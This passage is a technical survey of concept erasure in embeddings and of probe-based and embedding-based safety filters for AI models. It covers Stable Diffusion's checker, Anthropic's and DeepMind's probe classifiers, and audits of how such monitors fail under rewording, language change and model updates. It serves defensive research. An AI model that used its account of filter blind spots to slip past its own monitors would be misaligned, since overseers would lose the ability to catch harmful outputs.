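LEACE makes such small edits that it can erase a concept at every layer, a procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the erased states to the second, fit the next eraser there, and continue through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model wouldn't work, because each erasure changes the states that later layers receive.

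Researchers erased linearly encoded information about part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from seven language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the average error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions instead left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on linearly encoded part of speech, or on other information encoded in the same directions.

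The choice of eraser strongly affects such conclusions. SAL, an older method that ignores correlations between coordinates, raised the error to 3.24 bits, which would have made part of speech look far more important. In the smaller model BERT, erasing part of speech had its largest effect at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17. Experimenters who want to know where a model uses a concept should therefore prefer the eraser that removes less unrelated information.

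### Gender within a profession

Equal averages over a whole dataset can hide large differences within its subgroups. Suppose that 8 in 10 women in a dataset are nurses and the rest surgeons, and that the proportions are reversed for men. A linear score gives these values:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 5 | 8 |
| Surgeons | 0 | 3 |
| Average over everyone | 4 | 4 |

The overall averages for women and men are equal, as LEACE requires. But among nurses, women score 5 and men score 8, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell the person's gender from the score.

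He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When the concept and the task are associated, a linear score that distinguishes nurses from surgeons would, without adjustment, be higher on average for women. To make the averages for men and women equal, the score has to differ between men and women in at least one profession. Erasing gender so thoroughly that even non-linear classifiers can't detect it doesn't resolve the conflict, because any remaining information about profession would again reveal gender among people in the same profession.

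This probably explains one of LEACE's results on short biographies. After Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings, logistic regression could no longer detect it. A profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the difference rose to 0.158.

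He and colleagues tested the problem on image embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, a classifier given only the embeddings predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would, which suggested successful erasure even though the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

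Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the differences within each diagnosis but leaves whatever can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis itself. It recovered most of the linear task performance lost with LEACE and kept leakage within each diagnosis close to LEACE's level. The person releasing the vectors has to decide which protection matters, because no eraser can provide both without losing the linear task signal.

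### Erasing against non-linear classifiers

Several groups have tried to remove the non-linear information that linear erasure leaves in the four-point example. Adding non-linear features and then erasing linearly is not enough, because a classifier can recompute those features from the coordinates that remain. Suppose we add the square of the first coordinate as a third number, so that A becomes (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), while B becomes (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). LEACE now sets the third number to 0.5 everywhere, but a classifier can still square the first coordinate to tell A from B. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, make the same objection to methods that erase linearly in a kernel space, a large set of non-linear features that the program never has to compute explicitly. They argue that such methods protect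 only against linear classifiers in that space.

Obliviator instead trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence, based on how strongly any smooth function of the vector correlates with any function of the concept. With a suitable kernel, the measure is zero only if the two are independent. Akbari and colleagues report that non-linear classifiers could partly recover protected attributes after earlier methods, including ones that fine-tuned the whole language model, and that Obliviator withstood these classifiers. Its gradual steps also show how much task performance is lost as protection increases. However, a finite sample gives only an estimate of the dependence, so a low value can't prove that the true dependence is zero.

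Other methods use a non-linear probe to find what is left of the concept. Iskander and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, replaced INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and moved each vector along that network's gradient. *MANCE* (2026) runs a similar loop after LEACE. One of its tests uses pairs of chatbot responses, and the goal is to erase whether a response is safe while preserving which one people found more helpful. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports almost complete erasure of gender from GloVe vectors. In its experiments, the concept became harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions, so part of the protection comes from also discarding other information.

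*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the remaining choice as between linear methods, which non-linear probes can defeat, and non-linear methods, which are stronger but have limited guarantees. It proposes training an encoder to produce a version of the vector that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from that version and the concept's value. If the independence is exact, no classifier can recover the concept from the encoder's output, but training only approximates independence, so the result still needs testing.

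Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists. A vector could hold a concept in encrypted form, which no practical classifier would detect but anyone with the key could read. Real embeddings are unlikely to contain deliberate encryption, but the example shows that information can remain in a vector even when every classifier tried fails to find it.

### Stating a removal claim

"Not linearly readable" means only that linear classifiers can't detect the concept, so anyone who claims to have removed a concept has to name the classifiers that failed to detect it and the data they were given. Each check below supports a different claim.

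| Check after erasure | What a pass establishes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The projection on the concept direction is zero | The subtraction worked | Anything in the other directions |
| A linear probe fails on new data | That probe can't read the concept | Non-linear traces and differences within subgroups |
| Separate linear probes fail within each task class | Knowing the task doesn't help those probes | Non-linear traces |
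| Several kinds of non-linear classifier fail on new data | Those classifiers fail with that much training data | Whatever a different or better-trained classifier can find |

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) is a good model for reporting what remains after a concept is removed. It chooses its settings with a linear test, then checks the result with separate probes within each task class and a small neural network. Because the neural network still detects some of the concept, the paper claims only to preserve the task better at the same level of linear leakage, not to remove the concept completely.

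## Building and calibrating a filter on a concept's geometry

A concept filter computes a score from the vector of a text or image, then blocks the item or flags it for review if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The filter needs only one classifier that detects the concept well, whereas concept erasure fails if any classifier can still detect it. Filter designs differ in which vector they use and what they compare it with.

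| Design | Vector it reads | Score | Examples it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a concept | Embedding of a text or image | Cosine with the embedding of an unwanted phrase or picture | The phrase or picture, plus safe and unsafe examples to set the threshold |
| Similarity to the safe average | Embedding of a text | Cosine with the average of known safe examples | Apparently only safe ones |
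| Difference of means | Embedding or hidden state | Dot product with the safe average minus the unsafe average | Safe and unsafe |
| Linear probe | Usually a hidden state | Weighted sum of the vector's numbers | Safe and unsafe |
| Polynomial probe | Hidden state | Weighted sum that includes products of those numbers | Safe and unsafe, preferably many |
| Several boundaries | Hidden state | Several weighted sums, each with its own threshold | Safe and unsafe |

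A filter on embeddings can check the output of any model, because it needs only the finished text or image. A filter on hidden states can be used only by someone who runs the model and can see its internals, but it can stop a request before the model generates any output.

### The image checker shipped with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images from text prompts, came with a filter that measures similarity to unwanted concepts. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that embed images and phrases in the same space, so that a program can compare a picture with a phrase. Hugging Face's *safety checker*, the code that this model-sharing company distributes, stores 17 concept vectors and a threshold for each. Once Stable Diffusion has produced an image, the checker embeds it and computes for each concept k

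score(k) = cos(image, concept k) − threshold(k) + adjustment.

The checker flags an image if any score is above zero. Bumblebee, a re-implementation in the programming language Elixir, uses the same rule. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.22 and 0.15 with two concepts whose thresholds are 0.20 and 0.18. With an adjustment of 0, the scores are 0.02 and −0.03, so the first concept triggers the flag. An adjustment of 0.04 would raise the second score to 0.01, which would be enough to flag the image on its own.

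Three more vectors, marked "special care", have their own thresholds. If an image matches one of them, the checker raises the adjustment, which makes it stricter about that image. Boykis (2022) quotes the programmers' warning that a higher adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. Boykis concludes that content safety ultimately depends on human judgement, whatever the technology.

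The safety module's code compares cosines with thresholds, although the model card, as amended in Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, describes the check as a comparison of class probabilities. A cosine of 0.22 therefore doesn't mean a 22% chance that the image is unsafe.

Hugging Face deliberately hid which concepts the vectors stand for, to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. In a discussion of natolambert's proposed text for the model card, a user asked for at least a rough idea of what the filter detects besides nudity. Rando, Paleka and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that it targets sexual content and ignores violence. According to the conference magazine CVPR Daily, it can also unexpectedly block images generated from the prompt "Asian woman". Without a list of concepts and measured error rates, people who build on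 such a filter can't predict what it will miss or wrongly block.

### Why safe examples alone give no direction

Unsafe examples are often sensitive, costly to collect and incomplete, so a filter may instead average the embeddings of known safe answers and accept any answer similar to that average. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, calls this average a safe prototype. Shahin Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed scoring answers this way in 2025 to detect sleeper agents, models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. In their data, the triggered answers were on different topics from the safe ones, which made them easier to detect.

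Suppose every embedding has length 1, the safe answers average (0.6, 0.2) and the unsafe ones average (0.8, −0.1). Call these averages s and u. The score of an answer is its dot product with s, divided by the length of s. On average, safe answers score 0.632 and unsafe ones 0.727, so the expected gap between safe and unsafe is

(s · s − u · s) / |s| = (0.40 − 0.46) / 0.632 ≈ −0.095.

The unsafe answers look safer than the safe ones because, on average, they lie further along the direction of the safe average. The more unit vectors scatter, the shorter their average is. The unsafe answers are more tightly bunched, so their average is longer (0.81 against 0.63), and it points in a similar direction to the safe average, with a cosine of 0.90.

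If the unsafe average were (0.4, −0.1) instead, the gap would be about +0.285 and the filter would point the right way. The safe examples would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them alone which case applied.

The difference of means, s − u = (−0.2, 0.3), doesn't have this problem. The safe average scores −0.06 on it and the unsafe average scores −0.19. The gap of 0.13 is the squared length of s − u, which can't be negative, so the safe average never scores below the unsafe average on the examples used to compute the direction. The two groups' scores can still overlap heavily, because the gap is only between their averages.

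### The audit of the safe average

Kadadekar's audit, from October 2026, tested whether this happens with real text. A filter can appear to detect unsafe answers when it only detects topics that tend to attract them, so the audit held the prompts fixed in two human-labelled collections. It kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, and the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one answer to a prompt was safe and the other unsafe. The third collection, Aegis 2.0, served as an extra check, with unmatched prompts and answers labelled by a jury of language models.

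Kadadekar embedded the answers with four encoders. Two were the sentence encoders MiniLM and mpnet, which produce 384 and 768 numbers per text. The other two were Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, whose final hidden states he averaged over all tokens. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data. The ranges below cover all four encoders. Length and style don't depend on the encoder, so they have one value per collection.

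| Score | BeaverTails, AUC | PKU-SafeRLHF, AUC | Aegis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the answer | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style, including length | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

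On the human-labelled data, similarity to the safe average scored between 0.457 and 0.545, close to chance. The difference of means scored between 0.588 and 0.738 on the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained usable information. Answer length alone scored higher than the safe average on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis with every encoder, and came within 0.021 of it on BeaverTails. The style features scored higher than the safe average in all 12 combinations of collection and encoder.

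After correction for multiple tests, seven of the 12 results for the safe average differed significantly from chance, six of them in the wrong direction. The large reversals all came from Aegis, the collection with the weakest controls. The measured safe and unsafe averages resembled those in the worked example, with cosines between them of 0.825 to 0.999. In 10 of the 12 cases, the sign of the gap formula matched whether the AUC was above or below 0.5.

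Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because it would raise the AUC on Aegis from 0.358 to 0.642 but lower it on BeaverTails from 0.545 to 0.455. Choosing the sign would also require labelled unsafe examples, which could be used to compute the difference of means instead.

Controlling for the prompts also mattered, because a score computed from the prompt alone reached an AUC of 0.679 to 0.831 on the full BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF collections. On the matched prompts it fell to between 0.500 and 0.548. On Aegis it still reached 0.621 to 0.649, so part of the high result for the difference of means there may come from the prompts. Anyone evaluating a filter for answers can repeat this test by running the filter on the prompts alone, which takes little compute.

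### How many safe answers get through

An AUC doesn't measure how a filter performs at a particular threshold. Kadadekar therefore set each threshold on a separate validation set so that the filter accepted at most 5% of the unsafe answers. With 200 unsafe answers, for example, at most 10 could score above the threshold. He then counted how many safe test answers the filter accepted.

| Collection | Accepted by the safe average | Accepted by the difference of means |
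|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

At this setting, a filter that accepted answers at random would let through 5% of the safe ones, so the safe average did hardly better than chance. The difference of means did better on two collections, but its advantage on BeaverTails was small and uncertain. Even at its best, the difference of means blocked 71% of safe answers. The false-safe rate on the test data was also somewhat off target, ranging from 3.4% to 7.0% across both methods.

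Kadadekar also tried to avoid labelling unsafe answers by subtracting the average of an unlabelled mixture from the safe average. If a share π of the mixture is unsafe, the result should be

s − m = π(s − u),

where m is the mixture's average. This points in the right direction, but it is short when π is small. At 5% unsafe, it is a twentieth as long as the full difference. The safe averages of the two samples themselves differed by 0.64 to 1.40 times the full difference, which swamped it. The AUC was only 0.460 to 0.563 at 5% unsafe, compared with 0.563 to 0.710 when between 29% and 57% of the mixture was unsafe. Between 80 and 634 labelled unsafe answers from other prompts raised it to between 0.571 and 0.791. Ordinary traffic, where unsafe messages are rare, is therefore a poor substitute for a modest set of labelled examples.

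Kadadekar limits the conclusion to cosine similarity to a single average of safe examples. It doesn't cover methods that also model how safe examples spread around their average, encoders trained for safety, or guard models. The texts were all in English, and the audit didn't test attacks. He recommends the difference of means as a baseline but doesn't consider it a sufficient filter.

### Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and guard models

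The linear probe had the highest AUC in every part of the audit, and a probe on hidden states adds almost no computation to running a model. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) compared such a probe with other filters for AI agents that handle personal records. The filter has to detect requests for details the asker isn't entitled to. For example, an insurance agent may ask about a patient's policy, but not for information meant for the doctor.

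Their probe reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token in Qwen 2.5 7B. A second filter builds its direction from the features of a sparse autoencoder, weighting each feature by how much more active it is on violating prompts. The third, Llama Guard 4, is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

| | Linear probe | Sparse-autoencoder probe | Llama Guard 4 |
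|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for training | 2.5 billion | 10 million billion | Not published |
| Operations per prompt | 7,170 | 7,170 | 2.7 trillion |
| Added delay per prompt | 0.055 ms | 0.055 ms | 381 ms |
| Violating prompts missed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 0% | Under 1% | 75.7% |

The probe adds little computation because the model computes the hidden state anyway. The probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each of the state's 3,584 numbers. In a test with a larger agent, a complete run took about 6.03 seconds with or without the probe and 6.41 seconds with Llama Guard. Llama Guard was faster only when the filter stopped the run, at 549 milliseconds against 632, because it could do so before the larger model had processed the prompt.

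For the autoencoder probe, Das and Fioretto report a false-alarm rate of 0.0054% and an accuracy of 99.58%. With no missed attacks and equal numbers of violating and harmless prompts, that accuracy would imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, so the two figures can't come from the same threshold. They trained the autoencoder on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that poorly matches attempts to extract medical records. A more suitable training text might improve the probe, but it wouldn't reduce the computation the probe needs.

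The linear probe's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same prompt could appear in both training and test data. The test combined 80 prompts with 200 personal profiles to make 16,000 examples, and the split only kept identical combinations of prompt and profile from appearing in both sets. With 3,584 numbers per hidden state and only 80 prompts, the probe may have scored well partly by fitting individual prompts. Splitting the data by prompt would show whether it did.

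The comparison with Llama Guard also doesn't show that hidden states are generally better than text. Das and Fioretto trained their probe for this task, while Llama Guard is a general guard that received the privacy rules only in its prompt. A probe they trained on general harmful requests never exceeded 65% accuracy on the privacy task in GPT-OSS 20B. Training on the right concept evidently matters a great deal, whichever vectors the filter uses.

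For longer conversations, Das and Fioretto measure how the hidden state changes from turn to turn, project each change onto a trained direction w and add up the results. If a(t) is the hidden state after turn t, the intermediate states cancel:

Σ (a(k) − a(k − 1)) · w = (a(t) − a(0)) · w.

The filter measures how far the conversation has moved along w since it began. It detected all attacks in the insurance test within three turns, whereas Llama Guard missed 65% of them and flagged every harmless conversation. That test used only half of a set of 80 conversations. On a more varied set of 900 conversations, accuracy averaged 87% to 89% across turns.

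### Curved boundaries and several at once

A linear probe can't read a concept that depends on a product of coordinates. In the Othello example, a piece is black when m × t = 1, so a probe that includes the product m × t reads its colour perfectly. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *BEYOND LINEAR PROBES*, extend the probe in this way:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …,

where the z's are the numbers in the hidden state, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The next term contains products of three numbers, and so on up to five. They train the terms one degree at a time and leave the earlier ones unchanged, so the filter can stop after any of them.

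This lets the filter use extra computation only on difficult prompts. It converts the linear score into a probability and stops if the probability is below, say, 10% or above 90%. A score of 3 gives 95%, so the filter flags the prompt immediately. A score of 0.5 gives 62%, so it adds the next term. In their version, each further degree needs 64 dot products, compared with one for the linear probe, but few prompts need these extra terms. With suitable settings, the cascade was often as accurate as the full polynomial while using only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

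They tested it on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to deceive filters. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. The neural network in the table is small and was trained on the same hidden states.

| Model | Linear probe, F1 | Neural network, F1 | Polynomial, F1 |
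|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial scored at most 1.4 points higher than the linear probe on any model, although gains reached 10% for particular categories of harmful prompts. Changing the data mattered much more. The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on validation prompts drawn from the training collection, roughly 10 to 12 points higher than on the separate test set. On a fixed budget, collecting varied examples would therefore probably improve a filter more than using a curved boundary.

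Another approach keeps the boundaries straight but uses several. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe safe text as the inside of a polytope, a region enclosed by flat faces. A text is safe only if it satisfies every inequality

φ(k) · f ≤ ξ(k),

where f is a transformed hidden state, φ(k) the direction of face k and ξ(k) its threshold. Suppose the two numbers in f measure violence and breach of privacy, and each must stay below 1. The text (2, −2) fails because of violence. A single boundary on the sum of the two numbers would accept it, since the sum is 0.

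Chen and colleagues train the faces using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", yet some faces come to respond to particular subjects, such as kidnapping or bullying. With Ministral-8B, accuracy on one set of categories rose from 76.8% with one face to 82.5% with 40. However, many faces stayed inactive, and gains generally levelled off at around 30 faces.

As a classifier, the polytope was less accurate than a neural network of the same size on all three models tested. On Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 97.3% for the network. It did better at moving unsafe hidden states back into the safe region, which cut the average success rate of attacks on that model from 12.9% to 0.26%. The same procedure made Ministral-8B write incoherent text under many attacks, so a lower success rate can come partly from damaged output.

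*SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of named concepts to filter instructions for robots. The method finds a direction for each concept, such as gasoline or knife, and expresses the hidden state as a combination of a few of these directions. The score is a weighted sum of the absolute values of the harmful concepts' coefficients, with weights based on how dangerous a language model rated each concept. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system weakens the riskiest concepts in the hidden state and lets the robot continue.

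An operator can see which concepts raised the score, which is harder with a single trained direction. But adding up concepts captures little about how they relate, so a test set should include pairs such as "move the gasoline can away from the heater" and "put the gasoline can on the heater", which involve the same objects in different relations.

### Setting a threshold when harm is rare

Test collections often contain about as many harmful as harmless examples, but real traffic usually doesn't. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, a filter that detects 90% of harmful messages and flags 0.1% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones.

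| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful messages | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless messages | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only about 8% of the flagged messages are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, 99.9% of the messages flagged by the same filter would be harmful. For half the flagged messages to be harmful at the original base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

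The same correction applies to a probe's probabilities. A probe trained on balanced data might give a message a 99% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, dividing those odds by 9,999 gives a corrected chance of about 1%. This assumes that the probe's probabilities were accurate on balanced data and that harmful and harmless messages otherwise resemble the training examples.

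Whether to flag such a message depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful message is 100 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, flagging is the better choice when the actual chance of harm exceeds 1 in 101. In this example, that means setting the probe's threshold at about 99% instead of the usual 50%.

If a score separates safe from harmful content poorly, a strict limit on missed harm makes the filter block many harmless messages. In Kadadekar's audit, the difference of means accepted at most 26.3% of safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF at the 5% false-safe target. If that rate held for the million messages, the filter would block about 737,000 harmless ones to catch roughly 95 harmful ones. Ordinary messages may be easier to classify than pairs of answers to the same prompt, but they would have to be far easier for this filter to be usable.

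A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose a guard model checks only the 1,090 flagged messages, detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 81 harmful messages and about 10 harmless ones. At 381 milliseconds per message, this would take about seven minutes, compared with 106 hours for the full million. Oldfield and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found large savings from combining probes with language models in this way. The calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated errors, but the guard model may misclassify some of the same messages as the probe. It also can't recover the 10 harmful messages that the probe missed.

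Confirming a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless examples. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm. The WildGuardMix test set has only about 1,700 prompts in total, so even a perfect result on it couldn't confirm a rate that low.

The examples used to set the threshold also need to resemble the messages the filter will screen. Das and Fioretto first chose thresholds by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training conversations. With those thresholds, the filter took up to seven turns to detect all the attacks of two kinds it hadn't been trained on. With a threshold of 0, it detected them all within five turns but raised slightly more false alarms for one model. They made this comparison on the test conversations, so the advantage of 0 needs to be confirmed on new ones. Kadadekar likewise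 warns that his thresholds apply only to the collection and method for which he set them. Anyone adopting a published filter should set its threshold again on their own traffic, and repeat this if the encoder changes or if messages start to arrive in other languages or with deliberate rewording.

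## Judging how a concept filter holds up when inputs change

A linear filter reduces a vector to one number, its dot product with the filter's direction. Two vectors that differ only in directions perpendicular to it get the same score. With the direction (1, 0) and a threshold of 1, the filter flags both (1.2, 0.5) and (1.2, −7), and it passes both (0.9, 0.5) and (0.9, 50). In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions have no effect on the score. Most of these have nothing to do with the unwanted concept, but some may be related to it.

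The same arithmetic limits what the filter can detect in a text made of several parts. Averaging the parts' vectors and scoring the result gives the same number as scoring each part and averaging the scores. If three parts score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, their average is 0.57, and no weighted average can exceed 0.7. The filter will therefore pass a text whose parts are harmful only in combination. A later hidden state may reflect the combination, so a filter should also score the text after the model has processed all of it.

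### When the encoder changes

Updating the embedding model can break a filter even if the texts stay the same. Suppose the update rotates every vector by 40 degrees anticlockwise. The text at (1.2, 0.5), which the filter used to flag, moves to about (0.60, 1.15). Its score falls from 1.2 to 0.60, so it passes. A harmless text at (0.8, −0.8) moves to about (1.13, −0.10), and the filter now flags it. The distances between texts are unchanged, so comparing texts only with each other would not reveal the problem. Rotating the filter's direction by the same 40 degrees, to (0.77, 0.64), restores every score.

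Real updates can move a direction even further. Nabi measured a cosine of 0.453 between a small Qwen model's old and new directions, an angle of about 63 degrees.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such changes for a toxic-comment filter. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from two Qwen models, then altered the embeddings without retraining the classifier. Its AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 0.8. An operator monitoring only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

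It is less clear how small a change causes this collapse. Sahoo and colleagues describe a drift strength of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but in their formula for random drift, 0.02 is the typical noise added to each coordinate. Over 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. A shift of length 0.02 in one fixed direction would turn it by about 1 degree at most, but would add the same amount to every score, so it should hardly affect the ranking or the AUC. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report an AUC near chance for fixed shifts at the greatest strength, which their formula doesn't explain.

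They also warn that real updates may change embeddings differently. Their conclusion that instruction tuning makes a model harder to filter is weak because the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one had 0.6 billion.

Results from real updates are less alarming. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that the damage depends on the kind of update and on what the probe detects. Activation-aware quantisation, a way of storing a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by a median of only 0.006 over 120 cases, none of which counted as an operational failure.

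The threshold may need resetting even when the AUC is stable. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve and the filter flags 0.1% of them. If a model update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUC stays the same, but the filter now flags 0.48% of harmless texts, nearly five times as many. According to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), fine-tuning for safety changes the error rates at a fixed threshold more than a comparable amount of general fine-tuning does.

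How much a probe degrades after a model update also depends on the measure. Das and Fioretto found lower accuracy at most layers when they applied probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, and they recommend retraining. For the same pair of models, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* found that the false-alarm rate at the old threshold changed by less than a factor of two.

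### When the language changes

The direction that separates harmful from safe prompts in English may not separate them in another language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote versions adapted to the local culture.

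Let r be the average hidden state of the harmful English prompts minus that of the safe ones, and let q be the same difference within another language. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English difference remains:

retained share = (r · q) / (r · r).

If r is (4, 0) and q is (0.3, 2), the share is 7.5%. In the other language, the averages for harmful and safe prompts are still about 2 apart, but nearly all of that difference is at right angles to the English direction.

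In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the retained share for literal translations was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In six combinations the share was negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. Adapting the prompts to the local culture changed the share by at most 3.2 percentage points, so most of the loss came from the change of language.

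These figures describe a direction and don't measure the error rates of a working filter. A filter trained on Hausa examples might detect harmful Hausa prompts well. Topic differences between the safe and harmful prompts could also have affected q. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier work that found a shared refusal direction across languages covered by safety training, so the failure may be specific to languages with little training text. An operator can't assume that a filter will either work or fail in a new language.

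### Anthropic's two-stage filter

In tests, people have also evaded such filters by rewording their requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic guards Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by combining a linear probe with a second check that reads the text. Anthropic generates training examples for the system from a written "constitution" of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

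The probe reads hidden states from every layer while the model writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, reads the prompt and response together. This matters because a response can look harmless on its own. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier's score.

Each training conversation has one label, but the probe has to judge conversations that are still in progress. If a harmful and a harmless conversation start with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% chance of harm for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position by the exponential of its averaged score. If the averaged scores at two positions are −4 and 4, the first position gets about 0.03% of the weight. The probe can then score a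 harmless opening as harmless with almost no increase in training loss, even if the conversation later becomes harmful.

The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A serious failure means that an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | Serious failures found by testers |
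|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One text filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small text filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text filter combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The new system saves a large amount of computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. It refuses slightly more often than the two text filters, but its refusal rate of 0.05% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the first version in 2025.

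The 0.05% comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the filter alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic to see what it would have refused. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second stage, and the filter would have refused about 500. Anthropic calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure is a share of all queries, so some of the 500 refusals may have been correct.

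The evidence that the probe improves security is weaker. At the failure rate of the two text filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about half the time. A single failure in 1,736 hours of testing is therefore compatible with no improvement. Experts outside the paid testing programme had also found attacks on the version with two text filters that worked across many questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

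A test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges supports the combination more directly. The probe and the text classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Their scores were also less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so they were less likely to miss the same attacks. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the test set, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well. The main drawback was that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

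### Google DeepMind's probes for long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the filters now running in Gemini. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff. They were trained on only 3,175 prompts, none from the paper's long-prompt collections, but Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens.

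Averaging token scores works badly for long prompts. If a 50-token request scores 3 at every token and the other 9,950 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is −0.98, well below a threshold of 0. Using the highest token score would detect the request, but every additional token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold and these errors are independent, they will affect about 0.1% of prompts with 1,000 tokens but 59% of prompts with 900,000.

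Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that is a compromise between the two. A small neural network processes each token's hidden state, and the probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens. The probe's score is the highest of these averages.

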